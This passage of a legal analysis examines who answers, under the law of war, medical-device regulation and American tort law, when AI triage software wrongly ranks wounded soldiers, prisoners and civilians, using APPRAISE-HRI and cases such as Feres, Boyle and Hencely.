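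Control means the practical ability to prevent crimes and punish them. A colonel with no formal authority over an aid station still has control if the medics obey the colonel's orders and the colonel can discipline them. The official who bought the software normally lacks that control over medics, even if the purchase was careless.

The commander must also have known about the crimes or had reason to know. Under Protocol I, this includes having information that should have led the commander to conclude that crimes were being committed. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he "should have known", but a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. Suppose a monthly audit shows that medics are leaving bleeding prisoners untreated while operating tables are free. A general who never opens the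 report could be liable, but a civilian minister who never opens it might not be.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack the expertise to understand autonomous weapons. The same is true of triage software. This lack of expertise may excuse a general who fails to find a faulty weight in the code, but not one who ignores a plain table showing which patients died waiting for treatment.

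Finally, the commander must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power. A captain who cannot change the software can still report the fault and tell medics to sort casualties by hand. Punishing medics afterwards does not make up for failing to stop a crime the commander knew was coming, according to a tribunal ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network. The ruling also required no proof that the commander's inaction caused the crime, but the Rome Statute appears stricter, because the crime must be "a result of" the failure to exercise proper control.

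The ICRC considers command responsibility customary law in every armed conflict, including civil wars. Its *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) adds that individuals can be criminally responsible for violating common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for those wars.

### When no medic has committed a crime

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If medics leave B, the enemy soldier with abdominal bleeding, to die because B is an enemy, a commander who knew and did nothing may share their guilt. But a medic who trusts a ranking without knowing that it contains a hidden weight has no criminal intent, so the commander had no crime to prevent.

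Some lawyers would get around this by treating the machine as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders control autonomous weapons much as they control soldiers, since they can direct, limit and withdraw the weapons. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can do the same with any weapon, whereas command over people includes training, discipline and sending suspects to court. Spadaro's view is more convincing, and it applies even more clearly to software that only gives advice.

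Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that the outward act is enough to make a commander liable, even if nobody had criminal intent. They build on the view that a commander can be liable for failing to prevent a crime even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form an intent. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument also doesn't help when a medic is misled, because the medic has committed no crime to excuse.

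Command responsibility could still apply if an army programmer added the weight so that enemy wounded would die. An officer who knew and could have stopped this subordinate might be liable. Protocol I also mentions "penal or disciplinary responsibility" and refers to breaches in general, so a commander who let medics keep lightly wounded prisoners waiting could face discipline even though nobody had committed a war crime. Removing an officer from command is also much easier than proving a crime.

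### An order to favour the army's own wounded

Suppose a commander orders that the software give the army's own soldiers a weight of 2. D, the soldier with a chest wound, moves ahead of B, which lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.20. The commander has chosen the unlawful ranking, so direct liability fits this case better than liability for failing to supervise others.

The commander may also know more about the consequences than any medic does. A medic who makes this choice once cannot be sure that B will die. If the order displaces ten casualties like B, and each has a 0.50 chance of dying because of the delay, the chance that it kills at least one of them is:

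1 − 0.50¹⁰ = 0.999

A commander who understands these figures knows that the order will almost certainly cause a death. That knowledge might satisfy the International Criminal Court's strict test of intent, even where a medic's single decision would not. No court is known to have applied this reasoning to triage, and one might hesitate to convict on statistics about victims nobody could identify in advance. The defence would add that the same order saves about three of every ten soldiers like D. That is no medical reason to prefer D, because giving the surgical place to casualties like B would save five of every ten.

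If the medics know about the weight and carry out the order with criminal intent, the commander has ordered their crime. If the commander hides the weight from them, prosecutors could instead argue that the commander committed the crime through them. Spadaro describes this form of liability, called indirect perpetration, as using another person as a "tool". It fits a hidden weight because it doesn't require the medics to be guilty.

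Ordering a weight of 1.2 would be harder to prosecute as a killing. It changes only close cases, such as the choice between C and D, so it would be weak evidence that the commander meant anyone to die. The order would still breach the duty of impartial care, and a court-martial could treat it as dereliction.

The commander might also have approved a supplier's setting called "force preservation" without knowing that it contained a weight. Crootof, writing about autonomous weapons in *War Torts*, concludes that nobody is directly liable for a war crime unless someone intended the violation or acted recklessly. The result would be different for an engineer who knew what the setting would do. Helping someone commit a grave breach is a crime in Britain, and Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, warn that this can apply to people who work for AI suppliers.

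### What the state answers for

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including their medical service. Boutin explains that this responsibility generally requires no proof of individual intent or fault. If hidden weights have lowered the priority of enemy wounded, the state must remove those weights, offer appropriate guarantees that this will not happen again, and make reparation, even if every medic and commander acted honestly.

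The state must still have broken a rule to be responsible for a death that follows a wrong ranking. A weight that favours the army's own soldiers breaks Article 12 whether or not anyone knew about it. If a sensor slips unnoticed in a well-tested system, the state may have broken no rule, because its duty to care for the wounded is one of due diligence. Using an adult model on C could break a rule, depending on whether the army had tested the model on children, warned its medics and had anything better to use.

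Boutin sees a difficulty with highly autonomous systems because international law attributes human conduct to states, but an operator who cannot influence the machine may have done nothing that caused the harm. Boutin would look instead at earlier decisions, such as buying or deploying the system. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests treating fully autonomous weapons almost as organs of the state.

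Triage rarely needs either solution, because failing to act also counts as conduct. If B bleeds untreated in an army's aid station, that army's medical service has failed to treat B, no matter what produced the triage list. Even when an evacuation flight has no medic aboard, somebody decided to send the casualty alone.

Biased triage is also easier to challenge in law than biased targeting. Bruun and Bo (2025) note in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that the ban on adverse distinction clearly protects people in a party's power but applies less clearly to targeting. A wounded prisoner is plainly in the army's power, so the ban covers biased triage of prisoners.

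### Must an army review medical software?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This requirement almost certainly does not cover ordinary triage software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) defines a means of warfare as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that helps select targets qualifies, but navigation software does not.

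Klonowska (2022) reads the article more broadly and would include many decision aids, but only those meant for use in the conduct of hostilities. A triage drone that also sent enemy positions to the artillery would therefore need a review. Returning soldiers to battle sooner is a weaker reason to review software, because it would also make a field hospital a means of warfare.

Even for weapons, these reviews are a limited safeguard. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

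Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions is a better basis for a duty to test triage software. It requires every state to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions, which include Article 12. Buchan argues that this duty already obliges states to review new weapons before fielding them. The argument is at least as strong for software that performs a task the First Convention expressly regulates. However, Common Article 1 does not specify a testing procedure or a pass mark.

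National policy could supply these details. Britain's main guidance on military AI, JSP 936, sets requirements under five ethical principles, including reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm. But Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law, and they find no mention of legal matters in the passages on assurance, which is the process of checking that a system is fit for use. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires and tell developers early. For triage, the contract would need to state that the side a casualty belongs to must not affect the ranking, and specify how the supplier must test this.

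Commanders need not run the tests themselves. Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's expertise if they have good grounds for confidence in the system. But every setting needs testing, because changing a weight from 1 to 2 takes seconds and makes a lawful ranking unlawful. Bruun and Bo suggest that using representative data may be a legal duty, but warn that collecting more data about local people can increase surveillance.

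Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that an army cannot excuse skipping precautions by citing time pressure it created itself. The briefing concerns targeting, but the argument also applies to aid stations. An army that removed half its medics because it had bought triage software would have little basis for citing a shortage of medics as the reason nobody checked the software's rankings.

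### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. The user of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour, and its designers may not have chosen the rule that caused the harm. If so, the machine's error may kill someone without anybody deserving the blame.

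Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate this gap. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, explains that his objection rests on comparing machines' mistakes with those of human soldiers. The comparison works fairly well for triage, since a medic's honest errors are not war crimes either, although a faulty program can repeat the same error much more widely.

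Another reply is to blame people for deploying a machine they could not predict. This is persuasive when a ministry skipped an obvious test or a commander ignored a warning. It is less fair when they tested the machine carefully. Suppose medics alone choose the right casualty 70 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. Nobody can predict where the software will err, but using it is still the better decision. Punishing commanders for each error would give them a reason to keep the worse method. Spadaro quotes Crootof's similar objection that it would be "unjust" to hold commanders criminally liable for actions they can neither predict nor punish.

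Responsibility can also be shared. An engineer might fill missing readings with averages, an official might overlook the note explaining this, a commander might cut the training, and a medic might not look closely at B. An inquiry can criticise all four and correct each mistake, but a criminal court has to judge each person's own conduct and state of mind, so it cannot convict anyone of a killing by adding the four small mistakes together.

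Liability without fault avoids this problem by making an institution answer for the harm. It suits compensation and state responsibility, but imprisoning someone who did nothing blameworthy would be unjust.

| Why a casualty ranked too low | Who deserves blame | Does the state answer under the law of war? |
|---|---|---|
| A commander ordered a weight of 2 | The commander | Yes |
| The ministry skipped tests on children | The officials who skipped them | Probably |
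| Several people made small mistakes | Each for their own mistake | Probably, if the army fell short of due diligence |
| A well-tested program made an unforeseeable error | Nobody | Probably not, though it could choose to pay |

Only the last row describes a true responsibility gap, and medicine has always had deaths of this kind. The third row is more troubling, because an army could divide its decisions among so many people that nobody had enough information to be at fault. The army could prevent this by naming one officer to approve the software's settings, the groups it may assess and the response to each warning. That officer would need the test results and the power to switch the system off, or they would take the blame for errors without having the means to prevent them.

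## What do medical-device regulators check, and where does their authority stop?

An officer who must approve triage software can sometimes rely on a civilian regulator's review. In the United States, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence that a device works for a stated purpose and patient group. It does not review how an army divides care between its own soldiers and everyone else.

### When is triage software a medical device?

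American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. According to the text that the FDA (2026) reissued on 29 January, software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all of these conditions:

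1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood pressure reading or a published guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without directing a specific diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

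Triage software will usually fail the last condition. The FDA thinks that someone making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice and is more prone to automation bias. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions come from the statute.

According to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the January text clarifies that occasional vital signs do not usually form a "pattern" by themselves. This will help few triage tools, because the FDA still classes software as a device if it checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is deteriorating. In another FDA example, closer to battlefield evacuation, software uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The software does not analyse images itself, but the FDA classes it as a device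 because the decision is urgent.

| Software | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| APPRAISE-HRI, the US Army's bleeding app | Device | It analyses a stream of readings for an urgent decision |
| A drone that classifies injuries from video | Device | Ordinary footage counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose |
| A program that ranks casualties from typed findings | Device | The decision is urgent |
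| A chatbot that answers a medic's questions during prolonged care | Possibly not a device | The medic may have time to check its sources |
| The same chatbot, built for untrained soldiers | Device | The exclusion covers only advice to health professionals |

At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a large language model could qualify for the exclusion if professionals can check the basis for its recommendations. FieldCare GPT, the Pittsburgh chatbot, might therefore qualify when a medic is planning the next six hours of care, but not when the medic is treating a severed artery. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in February the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking a tool to help medical staff and commanders prioritise injured troops in real time. That tool would almost certainly be a device.

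### What clearance proves

A new type of device starts in Class III, the highest risk class, and needs full approval. The FDA can move it to Class II if a set of requirements for that type of device, called "special controls", is enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. Other manufacturers can then apply for clearance, known as a 510(k) after a section of the law, by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

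APPRAISE-HRI took this route. The Army's Surgeon General applied for clearance, and according to *K233249*, a copy of the FDA's database entry, the agency cleared the app on 5 April 2024, 190 days after receiving the submission. The app was compared with the Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability (AHI), hospital software described in Innolitics' *Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability (AHI)*.

| | AHI | APPRAISE-HRI |
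|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | Adults in hospital on a heart monitor | US service members after an injury |
| Input | Five minutes of heart signal (ECG) | Heart rate and blood pressure |
| Output | Stable or unstable, every two minutes | One of three bleeding-risk levels, every minute |
| Main validation | 222 patients at one hospital | 5,895 trauma patients at nine sites |

In its summary, which Innolitics reproduces with the FDA's letter, the Army acknowledges that the patients and surroundings differ but argues that the intended use is the same, because both products monitor blood-related conditions alongside other devices. That is a very broad idea of similarity, and the comparison alone would be weak evidence that the app works on a wounded soldier. Most of the assurance comes from the special controls that the Federal Register (2022) sets out for this type of device.

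| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Software | A full description and hazard analysis, covering sensor hardware, poor readings and user error |
| Algorithm | A scientific justification, and validation on an independent data set |
| Usability | An assessment showing that the design deals with the risk of misreading the output |
| Clinical data | A comparison with an accepted reference method, using data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use |
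| Labelling | Compatible sensors, warnings, key assumptions, advice on interpreting the output, and results for all intended populations |

The order identifies two risks of delayed or incorrect treatment, one from a software fault and the other from a user who misunderstands the software. Its special controls suit a monitor that informs the care of one patient at a time. In triage, a false alarm about D, the soldier with a chest wound, could also deprive B, the enemy soldier with abdominal bleeding, of the only surgical place. The controls do not require a test of how an error about one patient affects another.

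The usability evidence is also fairly limited. Army medics said in a questionnaire that the app was easy to use, and the summary reports that participants interpreted its output correctly. The summary does not give the number of medics or mention testing in darkness, in noise or with several casualties at once.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval", and a manufacturer that suggests otherwise misbrands the device. For APPRAISE-HRI, clearance means that the FDA accepted the evidence that the app separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients. It does not show that medics who use the app save more lives. The researchers ran the app on vital signs that others had already recorded, so no medic made a triage decision with it.

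### Using the app on an enemy soldier or a child

The FDA cleared the app for military healthcare providers to "screen U.S. Service members for hemorrhage risk" and to identify those who need emergency evacuation. Under the same indications for use, the app is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". These indications do not cover B, the six-year-old C or even a wounded allied soldier. The military product code restricts who may use the app, but not which patients they may use it on.

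Off-label use, or using a device outside its indications, is common and generally lawful in American medicine. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act leaves practitioners free to use a legally marketed device on their own patients for other conditions. The main restriction is on the manufacturer, which may not promote an uncleared use.

The Army both applied for the clearance and employs the medics, which is unusual. A medic who decides to assess B with the app is making a clinical choice. But if the Army instructed every medic in its training material to use the app on prisoners, the FDA could treat that as evidence of a new intended use, which might need its own clearance. The Army's knowledge that medics sometimes do this would not normally be enough on its own.

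Refusing to use the app on B could be adverse distinction. The label records which patients the Army asked the FDA to consider, and being American is not a medical reason. One useful test is whether the medic would also refuse the app to an American with the same body and wound. B is an adult, like D, so the medic would use it on such an American. If a monitor is available and the app would help, withholding the app because B is an enemy probably breaks Article 12.

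The answer is different for C because the app's developers tested it only on adults, so a medic could reasonably refuse to use it on an American six-year-old too. The medic therefore has a medical reason not to use it on C, provided they examine the child just as carefully in some other way.

Checking whether B is bleeding serves B's own treatment. This weakens the objection that using the app on a prisoner without clearance is an experiment, which the Geneva Conventions forbid. The objection would be much stronger if the Army monitored prisoners mainly to collect data for its next model.

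The Army could largely remove the problem for B by asking the FDA to widen the indications to all adult trauma patients whom military staff treat. Most of the evidence already exists, since the validation data are mostly civilian and fit the wider indications better than the current ones. Extending the label to children would require new data and probably a new algorithm. In the meantime, the instructions could say, as AHI's do, that nobody has validated the app on under-18s, and tell medics how to assess these patients without it.

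### The limits of the FDA's authority

The law provides a faster route for military emergencies. If the defence secretary determines that American forces face a specific and imminently life-threatening risk, the health secretary can allow the FDA to authorise an uncleared product. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA used this power in 2018 to give American forces access to French freeze-dried plasma. "May be effective" is a lower standard than ordinary clearance, so an army that used this route for triage software would need to do more of its own testing.

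The FDA can also speed up its ordinary review. Air Force Medicine reports that AI-GUIDE, a device that helps users reach a blood vessel quickly, has received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation. The designation brings faster attention from reviewers, but the manufacturer must still show that the device meets the usual standards.

Some software may affect triage without any FDA review. A general chatbot is not a medical device if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if a medic asks it to rank four casualties. A program that assigns seats in ambulances might count as administration, even though a hidden weight of 1.2 on the army's own soldiers would change who reached the surgeon first. It is also unclear whether the FDA would review software that an army writes for its own medics and never sells, because the 510(k) rules mainly concern commercial distribution. The Army's decision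 to seek clearance for APPRAISE-HRI was therefore valuable whether or not the law required it.

After clearance, the FDA depends on reports from manufacturers and users. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. Hospitals and some other facilities have ten working days to report a death. These rules work only if somebody links the harm to the device. If the app rates B as an average risk and B dies in another hospital two days later, the medic may never hear of it. The app might not have malfunctioned either, since its published results show that it gives many bleeding patients that rating. The Army could improve reporting by matching the app's logs with hospital outcomes for everyone it treats, including prisoners and civilians.

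A manufacturer also needs new clearance for an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. It must document smaller changes itself. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, but according to *K233249 APPRAISE-HRI*, this app has no such plan. Retraining the app on data from children would therefore almost certainly require a new submission.

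The 2024 summary lists only one compatible monitor, the ZOLL Propaq M, and Android versions 9 to 13, excluding 12L. An aid station with a different spare monitor for B, or newer phones, could not assume that the cleared version would work.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Among the uses it does cover, it lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. A program sold to both armies and ambulance services therefore falls under the Act. So does a military program later used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, according to the Act's preamble. The Act could apply if an army lent its triage software to the local hospital treating C. It is less clear whether treating C at the army's own aid station would count as a humanitarian purpose or as part of a military one.

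The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no matching general exclusion for armies. It puts software that informs decisions in its highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An app like APPRAISE-HRI could therefore face a stricter classification in Europe than in the United States. But the regulation lets national authorities permit a device without the usual assessment when this protects patients or public health.

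The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations contain no general exemption for the armed forces, but they apply mainly to products placed on the market. British hospitals can make some devices for their own patients without the usual marking, because those devices are not placed on the market. If the same reasoning covered software that the Ministry of Defence wrote for its own medics, the ministry's internal rules on AI would be the main check.

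### Can anyone sue the regulator?

An American regulator is very unlikely to have to pay damages for wrongly clearing a device. People can sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. Deciding that an app for assessing bleeding is equivalent to a program that analyses heart signals, or that mostly civilian data can represent soldiers, would probably count as policy judgement.

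The government may, however, face a claim when officials ignore a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. By the same reasoning, clearing a triage app with no clinical data might expose the government to a claim, since the special controls require such data.

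Even then, the casualties in the running example would face other barriers if wounded abroad. American soldiers such as A and D generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service, even when a civilian agency made the mistake. The law also excludes claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court has held that a claim arises where the injury happened, so B and C could not sue even if the FDA made its error in Maryland.

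British regulators' formal protection from lawsuits is somewhat weaker, but British courts seldom find that a regulator owes individual patients a duty of care. Anyone who sues for deliberate misuse of public office must prove bad faith, so an honest mistake would not be enough.

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices, and patients' ability to sue these companies depends on national law. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found one of them, TÜV Rheinland, negligent over breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone, although litigation continued. A notified body that certified triage software without checking the required evidence could face a similar claim.

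## Who can be sued, and who pays?

If a wrong triage ranking leads to a death, the family could seek compensation from the medic, the army or the company that made the software. Under American law, the result depends more on who the casualty was, where they were treated and who approved the faulty feature than on how bad the mistake was. The table applies to an American aid station abroad.

| Casualty | Can the family sue the medic? | Can it sue the government? | Can it sue an American company? | Money without a lawsuit |
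|---|---|---|---|---|
| American soldier (A or D) | No | No | Yes, unless the government approved the feature that did the harm | Life insurance, death gratuity, disability pay, medical care |
| Enemy prisoner (B) | No | Almost certainly not | In principle, on the same terms | Usually none |
| Local civilian (C) | No | Almost certainly not | In principle, on the same terms | A discretionary payment, if officials do not attribute the harm to combat |

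### Why the medic does not pay

Under the Gonzalez Act (10 U.S.C. § 1089), the only remedy for negligence by military doctors, nurses and medics on duty is a claim against the United States. The bill was meant to protect medical staff from personal financial liability, according to a White House file in the Ford Library.

This protection applies even when the family also cannot sue the government. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), parents sued an Army doctor over injuries to their baby during birth in Italy. The government was immune because the birth took place abroad, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a similar law for all federal employees made the doctor immune too. A medic who makes a wrong triage decision may still face disciplinary or criminal proceedings but will not owe the family damages.

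### Soldiers and the Feres doctrine

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that soldiers cannot sue the government over their service. It decided that the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows negligence claims against the government, does not cover service members' injuries that are "incident to service". One of the three claims before the court alleged that an Army surgeon had left a towel in a soldier's abdomen.

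The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) gives the Supreme Court's two main reasons for the doctrine: lawsuits would draw judges into military affairs and damage discipline, and the government already compensates injured soldiers through a uniform system. In a February 2025 dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas called the doctrine "indefensible as a matter of law, and senseless as a matter of policy". The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Legal Barriers that Undermine the Rights of Veterans and Service Members* (2025) quotes the dissent and argues that the court invented a restriction Congress never wrote.

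The argument about discipline is weak for a routine operation in Texas but stronger for triage under fire, where a judge might have to ask why a commander had provided only one surgical place. Even if the court overturned *Feres*, D's family would probably still lose, because the Tort Claims Act separately excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

In 2019 Congress allowed service members to claim compensation for medical malpractice, but the Pentagon decides the claims and no court can review its decisions. Under the U.S. Code, the malpractice must have happened in a "covered military medical treatment facility", which means a medical centre, hospital or outpatient centre. The regulations, in the eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), exclude care "in the field, battalion aid stations, ships, planes, deployed settings". The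 2019 law therefore doesn't cover mistakes made at the point of injury or in the care of a forward surgical team, where triage software is most likely to be used.

D might have a claim if the mistake happened later, in a permanent military hospital. But the regulations also exclude claims based on product liability, combatant activities or policy decisions about "patient triage". D's lawyer would have to blame a clinician's carelessness, such as ignoring visible bleeding, and could not claim that the software was defective or that the Army should never have adopted it.

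Few claims succeed even within these limits. *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that by May the services had received 764 claims and approved 73. They had paid about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress set aside for ten years. Of the 80 claims that the Department of War completed in fiscal year 2024, it offered settlements in 12, rejected 25 on their merits and rejected 27 because the claimant had not corrected an incomplete filing, for instance by supplying an expert report (*Medical Malpractice Claims*, 2026). Only two failed mainly because the care took place outside a covered facility. That count probably understates the rule's effect, since lawyers have little reason to file claims that it plainly excludes.

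The Pentagon also subtracts most military and veterans' benefits from any award for financial losses. Lauren Palladini, a former Army specialist, could not have any more children after an Army doctor cut an artery during a caesarean. Nieberg reports that the military approved her claim after six years but refused to pay for a surrogate, because her other benefits "fully offset" her medical expenses. Palladini says that most of her disability pay is for unrelated injuries, including some from parachuting.

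For most soldiers and their families, those benefits matter more than the claims system. According to the Congressional Research Service, survivors can receive a $100,000 death gratuity and, unless the soldier declined it, up to $500,000 in life insurance. Wounded soldiers may get disability pay and continuing medical care. D's family could receive $600,000 whether D died from the bullet, the wrong ranking or both. This is already no-fault compensation, but nobody has to investigate the ranking before paying, so the same error could go uncorrected and kill someone else.

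### Prisoners and local civilians

B and C have no life insurance from the American government, and the foreign-country exclusion keeps them from suing it for treatment abroad. The exclusion also affects American civilians. *Family sues Air Force over daughter’s brain injury from birth overseas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a family's claim over a birth at a base in Japan. Their lawyer says military families could get "much better treatment" if the malpractice happened in the United States.

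The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) cites a court that applied this term to support work "necessary to and in direct connection with actual hostilities". An aid station in a battle might meet that test, even though the Geneva Conventions protect its medics because they take no part in the fighting. B faces another obstacle because a 2006 law bars most suits against the United States over its treatment of people it holds as enemy combatants.

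C's family may be able to get a payment under the Foreign Claims Act, which lets military claims commissions pay up to $100,000 when the armed forces' noncombat activities injure or kill an inhabitant of a foreign country. The Act's stated purpose is to maintain friendly relations, so the family has no right to payment that a court could enforce. Nationals of an enemy country qualify only if the commission or the local commander considers them friendly, which would normally exclude B.

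Whether C qualifies depends on what officials regard as the cause of death, since C was wounded in combat but the wrong ranking delayed treatment. If the mistake happened in a quiet hospital two days after the battle, a commission could reasonably treat it as noncombat negligence. It probably would not if the mistake happened during an attack. The Navy's rules under a related law, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Military Claims Act*, exclude claims resulting "directly or indirectly" from combat. Similar wording in the Foreign Claims Act gives officials a reason to refuse almost any claim that began with a war wound.

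American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan also made condolence payments without admitting fault. The usual limit was $2,500 for a death, so a soldier's family could receive 240 times as much as a local child's family. These payments were mainly for harm from military operations. C's family might have received one if an American bullet had caused the wound, but software ranking the child too low on a list would not necessarily have qualified.

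Foreigners have also lost a way to sue American companies. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 had allowed some suits in American courts for serious violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims of this kind, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains. The blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) describes the effect on three men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A jury had awarded them $42 million against CACI, a military contractor, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in August.

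B's and C's families could still sue a software company for ordinary negligence under state or foreign law. They would need an American lawyer, the software's logs and an expert to explain them. The government might also withhold evidence as a state secret, a possibility that Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* discusses.

### When is a company shielded?

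*Feres* protects only the government, so soldiers can sue the companies that supply it. The main defence for those companies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

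1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against effectiveness in combat, which is a decision for the government. If juries could make suppliers pay for those decisions, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would ultimately pay. The condition about warnings removes a supplier's incentive to hide a danger to keep the contract.

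The defence generally does not cover features the government did not choose. A government that orders a stock helicopter by model number, for example, has not chosen which way the hatch opens. The court also gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that specification and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so it normally cannot use the defence if it leaves the feature out.

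Several appeals courts later gave contractors much wider protection in war zones. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required.

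The majority held that Hencely's claims could proceed because the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct he complained about. Working in a war zone under military command did not by itself protect Fluor. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the trial would inevitably examine the Army's decision to let a former Taliban member work on the base. This objection is serious and would also apply to triage software, since any supplier would try to blame the army's training or staffing. But the majority's rule still protects decisions the military itself made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the ruling also overrides the broader tests other appeals courts had used, although Congress could restore wider immunity.

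### Approved weights, hidden flaws and unseen updates

No court is known to have applied these cases to triage software. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal analysis, predicts considerable litigation over how *Boyle* applies to AI. The table gives the likely results.

| What caused the wrong ranking | Is the company shielded? |
|---|---|
| The army ordered a weight of 1.2 on its own soldiers | Probably, unless the order's illegality removes the defence |
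| The army approved the whole model without examining the faulty feature | Doubtful |
| The army set only an accuracy target, and the company chose the method | Probably not |
| The company knew that the model failed on children and did not say so | No |
| The company installed an update that the army had never seen | Probably not |

An explicit weight fits the *Boyle* defense most closely, because an officer chose the feature that did the harm. But such a weight breaks Article 12. In *Hencely*, the majority cited an 1804 case in which a naval captain had to pay for seizing a Danish ship, although he had acted on orders, because the orders exceeded the President's legal authority. B's family could argue that an unlawful order cannot protect a software company either. This is a good argument, but *Boyle* does not list a lawful specification among its conditions, so the company might still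 win.

Approval means much less when it covers a trained model with millions of internal numbers. An officer can sign for the exact file without knowing that it replaces a prisoner's missing readings with averages. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the conditions on specifications ensure that an official considered "the design feature in question". By that reasoning, a signature on the file should not be enough. The company would have a much better defence if it had told the army how the model handled missing readings, provided error rates for casualties without monitors, and received written approval of that method.

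The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A company loses the defence if it tests its model on children and hides the poor results, but it has nothing to disclose if it never runs the test. This gives companies a reason not to test, which the army can counter by requiring specific tests in the contract. A company that skips those tests has departed from its instructions, much as Fluor allegedly did.

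An update the army never saw is the easiest of these cases if the contract requires the army to approve every change. If the contract allows automatic updates, the company may argue that the army authorised them, but it should not get the defence, because the army did not decide how a particular update should rank C just by allowing updates in general. The defence could still protect the company if the update changed only the screen colours and a feature the army had approved caused the death.

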